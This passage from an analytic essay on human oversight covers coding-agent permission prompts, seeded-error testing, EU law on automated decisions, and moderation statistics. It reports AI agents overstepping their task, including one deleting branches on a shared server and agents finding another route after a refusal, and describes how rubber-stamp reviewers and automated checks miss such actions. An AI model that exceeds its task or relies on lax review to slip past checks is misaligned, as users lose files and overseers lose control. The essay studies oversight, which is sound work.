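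Other people did much of the remaining work. Safety spotters stood in the field, a crew changed the drones' batteries, and someone walked through the launch area to revive robots disabled during the exercise. The objects to be found carried printed tags that a camera could easily read. Both commanders had worked on the project since 2017 and helped develop the system, so an ordinary operator might not get the same result.

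Adams and colleagues also measured the commanders' workload, but estimated the visual part with a model because the headset could not track eye movements. They did not measure how many of the robots' mistakes the commanders noticed. The exercises show that one person can direct a large group through plans and general orders, which is mostly rule-setting influence. The exercises provide little evidence about whether that person could catch a single robot doing something wrong.

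### Queues near capacity

Hemmatian and colleagues observe that human gatekeepers were a minor concern in older network research but are central to the structure of hybrid teams. That position gives them influence but also makes them a bottleneck.

A standard formula from queueing theory shows how the delay grows. If requests arrive at random, review times vary randomly around an average, and one person handles requests in order, then

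mean time from arrival to decision = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

For a reviewer who can handle 30 requests an hour, or one every two minutes, it gives these results:

| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 21 | 70% | 7 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour |

Increasing the number of requests from 24 to 29 adds about a fifth to the work but makes the delay six times as long. At 30 or more, the queue never stabilizes.

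The basic fan-out formula gives the number of agents that would take up all of a supervisor's time, such as five agents that each need five minutes in every 25. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A supervisor who stayed below that level could handle only three of the five agents.

The harm from a delay depends on whether the agents stop while they wait. With a human in the loop they do, so the queue can't grow longer than the number of agents, and the main harm is idle machines. With a human on the loop, the agents keep working, and time in the queue adds to the kind of delay that multiplied the losses at Knight Capital.

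A reviewer under pressure can clear the queue by reviewing faster. Someone who spends one minute on each request instead of two can handle 60 an hour. If 29 requests arrive each hour, this cuts the mean time from request to decision from an hour to about two minutes. A manager who tracks only delays would see a large improvement even if the reviewer had stopped reading the requests.

That pressure is growing in software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If reviewing a line of code took as long as before, a team that used to spend a tenth of its time on review would now have to spend four-fifths of it.

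### How programmers supervise several agents

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight of them usually ran three agents. The most each developer had run side by side ranged from three to eight, although one also handed small, separate tasks to 20 agents in the cloud. They had started running several agents to use the time they spent waiting for one to finish. One developer who ran five or six was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it.

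The developers missed agents that had stalled or needed input and forgot which window belonged to which task. They also could not have read everything the agents wrote. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about five, so a single agent can write at least six times faster than its supervisor reads.

Long and colleagues then built a supervision tool with a shared plan, a log of each agent's work and a display showing which agents needed attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they finished tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak. Their ratings of how much control they had and how well they redirected the agents did not improve significantly. A study of 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement, and these were only self-ratings. Still,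 the result is a reason not to use fan-out as a measure of influence, since the tool raised the number of agents people supervised without clearly helping them change what the agents did.

### What happens at the permission prompt

Coding agents can do damage quickly, such as by deleting files or publishing private data, so many ask for permission before running a command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also show the user a plan before it starts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans.

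To find out whether people were checking commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% among testers who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

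The testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through. In this test, also having a person approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic sells the product and published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose and less reason to care. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Unless Anthropic chose at random when each tester saw the command, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

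Even so, 17% is a poor result for people who had seen few prompts. Fatigue can explain some of the later decline, and the deference described in the previous section may explain some of the rest. But prompting these reviewers less often would not be enough to make them reliable.

People did much better in an experiment outside Anthropic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve each action blocked 142 of the 238 actions that went beyond the agent's task, or about 60%. But each participant faced seven such actions, compared with one in Anthropic's test. Frequent errors give people more reason to look for them, so Anthropic's figure may be closer to what happens when dangerous commands are rare.

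The prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these the user had allowed actions without any prompt, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what would happen, with some reports having both problems. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Like the Citigroup trader who faced 711 warnings, these users had formal authority over a decision but got little help from the screen in making it.

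Many users have also switched off some of the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and that about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain commands in advance. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Users never see some dangerous commands, so they stop a smaller share of them than their detection rate suggests.

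In an earlier test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Real users might catch more of what the check misses than the paid testers' six out of 116, because users know better than any classifier what they meant, whereas the testers had no intentions of their own for the project. Anthropic does not consider the check a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

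### Approval rates and seeded errors

A 97% approval rate does not by itself prove that a reviewer is approving commands without checking them. If 99% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them.

If p is again the error rate, d the detection rate and f the share of correct outputs rejected,

approval rate = 1 − [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose an agent asks permission to run 1,000 commands, five of which are dangerous. One reviewer rejects all five, along with 25 harmless ones. Another rejects 30 at random, which on average stops 3% of the dangerous ones. Both reviewers approve 97% of the commands, so the approval rate can't be used to tell them apart. It depends on three unknown quantities, which are the share of commands that are dangerous, how often the reviewer rejects dangerous commands, and how often the reviewer rejects harmless ones.

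The same objection applies to the 39% of plans that users rejected. Users may have found mistakes, changed their minds or preferred another method. The figure does suggest that people reject plans to change the agent's course, which is influence even if the original plan had no error, but it does not show how many bad plans they let through.

Repeated approval is a poor sign of trust. Interviews and other evidence in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggest that users may approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. A tool that treats past approvals as preferences could therefore remove a check that the user never chose to give up.

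Seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real items, solve the problem because whoever plants them knows how many there are. The share that reviewers catch is therefore a direct estimate of d. Anthropic's planted command was a seeded error. Approving it was harmless because Anthropic had changed only the text that testers saw.

An employer could do the same with its own staff, on their own projects. If it planted 50 dangerous commands over several months and reviewers stopped seven, the estimate would be 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 26%. That is imprecise, but it would rule out reviewers catching most dangerous commands. The employer should also count how often reviewers reject harmless commands, since a reviewer who rejects everything would stop every dangerous one.

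Seeded errors test reviewers only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and reviewers may learn to recognise them if they look artificial. Planting many also makes errors more common than normal, which probably makes reviewers look harder. This is a drawback for measurement, though an employer might welcome it as a way to keep reviewers alert.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users seem to supervise differently from beginners. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with about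 ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but a user who has approved everything in advance can object during the work only by interrupting, so more interruptions do not necessarily mean closer attention. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The figures are group averages, so the people who interrupt most may not be those who approve automatically.

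Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the user interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. If the same proportions held for experienced users, they would be correcting or informing the agent in about 3% of turns. These interventions are real supervisory influence, but nobody knows how many turns needed correction or more context.

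The agent also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches. These stops use human attention efficiently when the agent recognizes its uncertainty. But when it is confident and wrong, nothing prompts it to ask, and the supervisor has to notice the problem unaided.

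### Reviewing plans or reviewing actions

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms have independently moved beyond approve-or-reject prompts. They let people review plans, edit proposed actions and redirect an agent mid-task, and they flag actions that cannot be undone. This either concentrates human influence or gives some of it away, depending on which mistakes matter most.

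Suppose someone asks an agent to make a shop's website faster, and the agent plans to remove the customer reviews. The person can reject that plan in one decision, but if they see only the individual commands, they have to spot the mistake in perhaps 200 file edits that each look harmless. Approving a plan is a small form of rule-setting influence because it settles the goal and the method before the agent acts.

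Rejecting a single command can also achieve less than it seems to. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents, by design, look for another way to proceed after a refusal. They can stay within their permissions and still do more than the task required. Objecting to the plan is more likely to address what the agent is trying to do.

Plans leave out details, however, and some of the worst mistakes are in the details. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. A plan to delete old branches would have looked fine, so someone reviewing only the plan would have missed the problem. Interrupting the agent works only if somebody is watching at the right moment.

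General rules written in advance are not an adequate substitute for approving each action. In the experiment on overreach, people who wrote their own permission policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action. That figure comes from the first 94 participants, only 16 of whom wrote policies, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, it is a reason not to generalize from the trading cases, where preset limits did better than people. A limit on the value of an order is easier to write than a rule that anticipates every way an agent might exceed its task.

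Oversight would work better if people reviewed plans, software checked routine commands, and only the few actions that are hard to undo needed human approval. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, 1,000 actions would produce about eight approval prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues more generally that sending every action to a tiring reviewer can be less safe than sending only a few. But since even Anthropic's fresher testers missed most dangerous commands, the remaining prompts would also need a plain explanation of what the command will do and why it cannot be reversed.

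If users stop only about one dangerous command in seven, they give up little under this division, because they already had little influence over individual decisions. They could also spend the time they now spend on prompts on plans instead. If the true figure is nearer the 60% in the overreach experiment, they give up much more, and the quality of the automated check becomes critical. Some influence also passes from users to the company that writes the check's rules. Anthropic's check has more than twenty default rules for what to block. Users can adjust them, but most probably won't.

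Programming suits having one person supervise many AI agents because people can usually test code and undo changes before release. People have fewer chances to correct a mistake when an agent sends payments or emails customers, so reviewing its individual actions matters more.

People also keep some influence as long as agents cannot finish the work without them. If nine in ten of a company's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, its engineers would have influence because most changes would not happen without them. That figure would not measure how much they altered, because a brief instruction and a day of rewriting could both count as steering or contributing. It would also probably fall as the models improved.

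We don't know how often users catch flawed plans. Anthropic planted a dangerous command in its test but did not report planting a flawed plan, so we can't tell whether the users who rejected 39% of plans were rejecting the right ones. A company could find out by giving its engineers some plans with a known flaw, such as a step that deletes the only backup, and counting how many they approve.

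## Human sign-off required by law

Programmers can mostly choose how closely to check their coding agents, but the law sometimes requires banks and welfare offices to have a person take part in decisions about other people. This requirement protects the people affected only if the person taking part has real influence over the decision, which is much harder for legislators to require than presence.

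### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

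An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. It must then offer safeguards, including the person's right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. In these cases, a human reviews the decision only after the machine has made it, and only if somebody asks.

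The weak point is the word "solely", because Article 22 does not specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. Read literally, it might require only one click. European data protection authorities rejected that reading in their guidance, which requires more than a "token gesture". Under Britain's version of the law, *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. That should rule out a perfunctory click, but someone still has to decide what counts as meaningful.

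### The SCHUFA judgment

A machine can also settle a matter before it reaches the person who formally decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that lenders made the actual decisions.

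The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused loans to consumers with low scores in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that, on a narrower reading, nobody would have to explain the score to OQ, who had been refused a loan. SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, would have no duty to explain it because it had made no decision, and the bank generally would not have the information.

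The ruling comes close to the counterfactual test of influence, because the court looked at what determines the outcome and not just at who signs. It also places the legal duties on the company whose score influences the outcome. However, it does not require the bank's loan officers to do anything differently.

The judgment does not specify how much reliance counts as strong. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of what lenders do. A bank that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores probably draws strongly on the scores, but it is unclear whether one that refuses 70% does. We also cannot tell from a refusal rate how carefully anyone looked at the applications, just as we cannot tell from approval rates how carefully coding-agent users review what they approve.

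### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the other end, by regulating the systems that people oversee. Its human-oversight rules cover "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in education, credit scoring and public services. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to:

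- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires overseers to catch a particular share of errors or sets a minimum time per case, although "support" could be read to include time. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

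Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act gives only the provider an explicit duty concerning automation bias, although the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload. They argue that deployers should share the duty. They also warn that providers may think it enough to notify overseers that the bias exists, which would be a poor remedy given the mixed results of the warning experiments described earlier. A provider worried about compliance could instead overcorrect by designing a system that encourages people to overrule it too often, and the deployer and the people affected would suffer from the extra errors.

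None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those in education and public services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the Annex III uses.

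Complying with the AI Act does not necessarily satisfy the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that after the SCHUFA judgment, a bank could give its loan officers full authority and train them about automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR if the machine's output determines the result in practice.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that rules like these require. He collected 41 policy documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on American risk-assessment tools. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

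Green finds a problem with each approach. In most of the controversial cases, a person already makes the final decision, so a restriction on solely automated decisions does not affect them. It may even give organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer. Discretion helps little if people are bad at judging when to use it. Police in London believed matches from a live facial recognition system three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges, by contrast, often overrode a tool's advice to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. None of the policies defined "meaningful" oversight. It usually includes the authority to override the tool, which those judges already had.

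Green then argues that these rules do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. Officials who expect a caseworker to catch the errors may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected. If it harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker.

He does not conclude that governments should leave decisions to machines. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it should have to justify this in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then win public approval. These requirements would move human influence from single cases to the choice of system, which is rule-setting influence.

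### Testing oversight, and valuing it for other reasons

Some of Green's evidence is open to dispute. As he acknowledges, staff overrode many of the errors made by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate. Judges who detain more people than a tool recommends may be considering factors the tool leaves out, though this would not easily explain the racial difference.

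A broader reply is that oversight can be tested, so a law need not assume that people are good or bad at it. The Swedish breast-screening trial compared two complete arrangements of radiologists and software, and a welfare office could run a similar comparison. Green would presumably welcome this, since his proposal requires such evidence. The remaining dispute is over the default. Green would keep an algorithm out of use until the agency had shown that oversight worked, while the AI Act requires effective oversight without defining a test for it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that defining when oversight is "effective" is a challenge and that methods of checking compliance are likely to be complex.

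People can also value a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. Suppose a welfare office cuts someone's benefit for missing an appointment while they were in hospital. The software may have no field for this, but an official can listen to the explanation, decide whether it is a good excuse and give reasons that the claimant can challenge. Green cites Reuben Binns's argument that justice in individual cases requires human judgement wherever a decision involves ethics or context. He also cites Aziz Huq, a law professor who is sceptical of a general right to a human decision.

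This seems a good reason to keep people involved in some decisions even if they make as many mistakes as the machine. But it doesn't justify rubber-stamping, because an official who never hears the claimant, or isn't allowed to act on what the claimant says, provides none of these benefits. The right to contest a decision, which the EU's Digital Services Act also gives to users of online platforms, is useful only if the person reviewing the challenge can change the decision.

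### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. It used data such as age, education and work history. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, it also used 15 items from an interview conducted at a computer. The questions sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to choose from preset answers. There were 22 for the question about the main obstacle to returning to work. The algorithm put 2% of people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

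Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the profiling excluded many unemployed people from employment programmes and gave them no right of appeal. The clerk was therefore the main safeguard against a wrong profile.

About a third of registered people were in profile III. Clerks were allowed to change the computed profile but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to a 2019 report by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions.

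This figure alone does not prove that clerks were rubber-stamping, and it may miss some of their influence. A clerk who thought someone deserved more help could have chosen a different preset answer during the interview without this appearing in the statistics as an override. The better evidence is about the clerks' working conditions.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes these conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It adapts the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed, and applying them to the Polish system gives the following results:

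1. Overseers need a way to intervene and override the system. The clerks had one, at least formally.
2. They need the information to understand and evaluate its decisions. The clerks had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess.
3. They need agency, meaning that they can actually override a decision when appropriate. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, so a clerk who disagreed with the algorithm risked a conflict with the boss.
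4. They need fitting intentions, such as wanting decisions to be fair. There is no sign that the clerks lacked these, but managers' fears could easily have mattered more.

The EDPS treats all four conditions as necessary, so the Polish arrangement fails. The EDPS also lists providing enough time among the organisation's responsibilities, and the arrangement fails there too because the clerks had excessive workloads.

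The fourth condition is probably the hardest for a law to secure. The EDPS describes an experiment on hiring and lending that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff could in theory stop a wrong notice, but management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

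### Cigna's bulk denials

The American health insurer Cigna is a more extreme case. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, using internal documents and interviews with former employees, that Cigna's software checked whether the test or treatment on each claim was one the company accepted for the diagnosis. If it was not, the software sent the claim to the company's doctors, who rejected such claims in batches. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

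At that speed, 300,000 claims take about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours.

The doctors had the authority to approve a claim but no time to consider it. According to the former employees, the doctors signed the rejections without opening patients' files, so they lacked the information to disagree. Getting that information would have meant reading a file, which takes far longer than submitting a batch. In effect, the people who decided which treatments matched which diagnoses had already decided the claims.

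Cigna disputed this account. It described the process as a simple way to speed up payment for common, fairly inexpensive procedures, and argued that the process did not deny anyone care because the review came after treatment. A patient could still end up with the bill. Patients sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

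### What a regulator would have to measure

Cigna's 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that no real review took place, because nobody can read a medical file that quickly. But a longer time does not prove that a review was real. People in the emissions experiment spent nearly a minute on each figure and still missed many errors.

Regulators could get the times from records. The AI Act will require deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check the time stamps of oversight decisions for signs of inattention, since a single decision will rarely prove automation bias. If the logs also show whether reviewers opened the file, a regulator can work out coverage by counting only the cases that somebody looked at.

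The next thing to measure is whether reviewers notice errors. The EDPS reports that an external audit found Spanish police followed VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That rate has the same limitation as the Polish figure. Planting errors for reviewers to find would be more informative, and security screening offers a precedent. Software called Threat Image Projection adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times and shows operators whether they caught them. A regulator could require something similar for other reviewers.

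Seeding works only if the planted case has a known right answer, and many official decisions have none. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If an employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. A human overseer may still judge the selection fair, and European discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics.

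A regulator could get around this by changing the machine's recommendation and seeing whether the human decision changes with it. Suppose 200 clerks each assess the same invented file, and the machine recommends profile II to half of them and profile III to the other half. If four clerks in the first group choose profile III and 95 in the second group do, the recommendation has shifted the decision by 91 percentage points, and the clerks' own reading of the file hardly affects the result. If the numbers are 60 and 70, the clerks are mostly deciding for themselves. The test does not show whether they decide well, but the regulator can run it without knowing the right answer, and an invented file cannot harm a real applicant.

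A regulator could also measure how hard or risky it is for staff to disagree with a recommendation. It could compare how long it takes to override one with how long it takes to accept one, count how many overrides managers reverse, and check whether staff who often disagree miss their targets or get worse appraisals. In Poland, clerks were allowed to change a profile, so an inspector who checked only that would have found nothing wrong.

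Regulators may not need a new law to ask for such figures. The GDPR already requires organisations to be able to show that they process personal data lawfully. If a bank says Article 22 does not apply because its staff review every case, a regulator can reasonably ask how often their review changes the result.

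## Human decisions in automated content moderation

Unemployed people in Poland met the clerk who could change their profile, but people whose posts are removed from a social network rarely deal with anyone, because software makes most of those decisions. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, allows companies to remove a post automatically and requires them to involve people only if a user complains. It also requires platforms to publish figures that outsiders can use to estimate how much people still decide.

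### From upload to removal

In May 2026 TikTok removed a post for harassment and bullying after somebody reported it, according to the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026). The entry is in the DSA Transparency Database, a public collection of the "statements of reasons" that platforms must give when they restrict a post or an account. It does not include the post, because the database has to exclude personal data (*Record Sufficiency*, 2026). But posts like this one usually go through similar steps, and people make decisions at each step.

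A company's staff make the first moderation decision when they write the platform's rules, long before a post appears. In the first half of 2025, platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions on their own rules and hardly any on reports that a post broke the law, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). A company such as TikTok therefore mostly decides for itself what counts as harassment on its platform.

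When someone uploads a post, software typically computes a short code, or fingerprint, from each image or video and compares it with those of known banned material. Somebody decided to ban the original, and the software applies that decision to every copy. If a moderator lists a news photograph as terrorist propaganda by mistake, the software will also remove it from newspapers' accounts.

If nothing matches, a classifier gives the post a score that estimates how likely it is to be harassment. The classifier learns from many earlier posts that people have labelled as harassment or as acceptable. A language model can apply a written policy more directly, so the people who write its instructions do some of the work that labellers used to do.

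Managers then choose thresholds. Suppose a company automatically removes posts that score above 0.95 and sends those between 0.60 and 0.95 to moderators. Say 10,000 posts a day score between 0.90 and 0.95. If a manager lowers the upper threshold to 0.90 without looking at any of these posts, software will remove them all instead of sending them to moderators. If a tenth of them broke no rule, the company will remove 1,000 posts a day that a careful moderator would have left up.

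A moderator who sees a post can consider things the score leaves out, such as whether two friends are joking. This is decision-level influence, but it can extend further if the company uses moderators' decisions as labels for its next classifier. Users have some influence at this stage too. TikTok recorded that it removed the post in May in response to a report, so whoever reported it probably changed the outcome.

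### How much the software decides

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025, and automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). The figures for the next half-year come from Social Media Today's *TikTok continues to add users in EU* (2026). The last two rows of the table follow from the other rows and from TikTok's report that it added 64 moderators since the previous period.

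| TikTok in the EU | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 112 million | 104 million |
| Share without human review | 93.8% | 94.1% |
| Removals with human review | about 6.9 million | about 6.1 million |
| Moderators | about 3,670 | 3,738 |

The 112 million total includes comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, so it is not comparable with earlier totals. *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*, from the same publication, gives one of those earlier totals, 21.2 million removals for the second half of 2024.

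The automation rate also leaves out much of what moderators do, because it counts only removals. In the first half of 2026, human-reviewed removals came to about 1,640 per moderator, or roughly 13 per working day. Moderators can judge far more posts than that in a day, so they probably spend most of their time on posts they leave up and on appeals.

To calculate coverage, one would need to know how many posts people looked at, including those they left up. TikTok's worldwide figures at least give a lower limit. In the last quarter of 2025 it removed 175.3 million videos, or about 0.5% of uploads, and automated technology handled 152.6 million of those removals, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies about 35 billion uploads. If people were involved in removing the other 22.7 million videos, they helped take down about one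 upload in 1,500.

Checking every upload by hand would be very expensive. At ten seconds each, reviewers would need about 97 million hours to check 35 billion uploads, which would take nearly 200,000 people working full time for the quarter. A company that wants to check every post therefore has to let software make most of the first decisions, and human influence depends on who sets up the software and what happens after it makes a mistake.

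TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". Even at face value, this means that about 2.5 million of its roughly 105 million automatic removals in those six months were mistakes. In its first DSA report, TikTok (2023) considered the outcomes of users' appeals the relevant measure of how well its automated moderation worked. If the 97.6% uses the same measure, any removal that nobody contested counts as correct.

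### What the EU database can and cannot show

The Transparency Database should allow outsiders to check such claims. The European Commission counts 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms over 180 days, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. But this overall share is a poor guide to social media, because a few marketplaces dominate the total. Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month, according to an independent site, also called *DSA Transparency Database*, that aggregates the records.

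Platforms have to report in separate fields whether software found the content and whether software made the decision about it. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation during an election, uses both fields. The distinction matters for human influence because a moderator may still decide what happens to a post that software found. However, neither field shows how long the moderator looked at the post or whether they ever disagree with the software.

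Some of the entries are also unreliable. Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded no fully automated actions in the database, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). X, formerly Twitter, reported some automation in its reports and none in the database. Anyone relying on the database alone would have concluded that people were involved in every decision on all three platforms.

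Since early 2026, platforms have had to use a common template for their reports, with the same content categories as the database. The European Commission expects this to make mismatches between the two easier to find (*Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). It will not expose a mistake that a company makes in both.

The reasons platforms give for moderation decisions are often too vague to be useful. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites research that found most submissions to the DSA's transparency database give only a violation of the platform's terms as the reason. The most frequently reported violation in the database is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". A user who receives a reason like that has little idea what to argue in an appeal. The DSA requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but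 sets no benchmark, so each platform decides how much detail is enough.

### Appeals to the platform

Under Article 20 of the DSA, users can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months after a decision. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. It must reverse a decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds.

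Complaint handling is the only stage where the DSA requires human involvement in individual moderation decisions but, like the GDPR, the DSA sets no minimum for what the person must do. A company might have a language model write a verdict on each complaint and an employee approve the verdicts in bulk. The company could argue that qualified staff supervised the process. However, the DSA's preamble calls for human review where platforms use automated means, which suggests that more is necessary.

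Users have contested about 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, according to the European Commission. In the second half of 2024, users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta and won 35% of the time, according to PPC Land.

These reversals are good evidence that users have real influence. In nearly 50 million cases, a user objected and the platform then changed the outcome in the user's favor. Platforms would probably have restored some of the posts anyway, for instance after fixing a faulty filter, but it is unlikely that they would have restored most of them.

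The 30% is not the error rate of all moderation decisions, because users choose which ones to contest. Suppose that platforms reverse every wrong decision that users contest and no correct ones. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, and users contest a share a of the wrong ones and a share b of the correct ones, then

reversal rate = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

The same reversal rate fits very different error rates, as these invented figures for 1,000 removals show:

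| Wrong removals | Share of wrong ones contested | Share of correct ones contested | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 7.2% | 100 | 30 |
| 100 | 30% | 7.8% | 100 | 30 |
| 300 | 10% | 10% | 100 | 30 |

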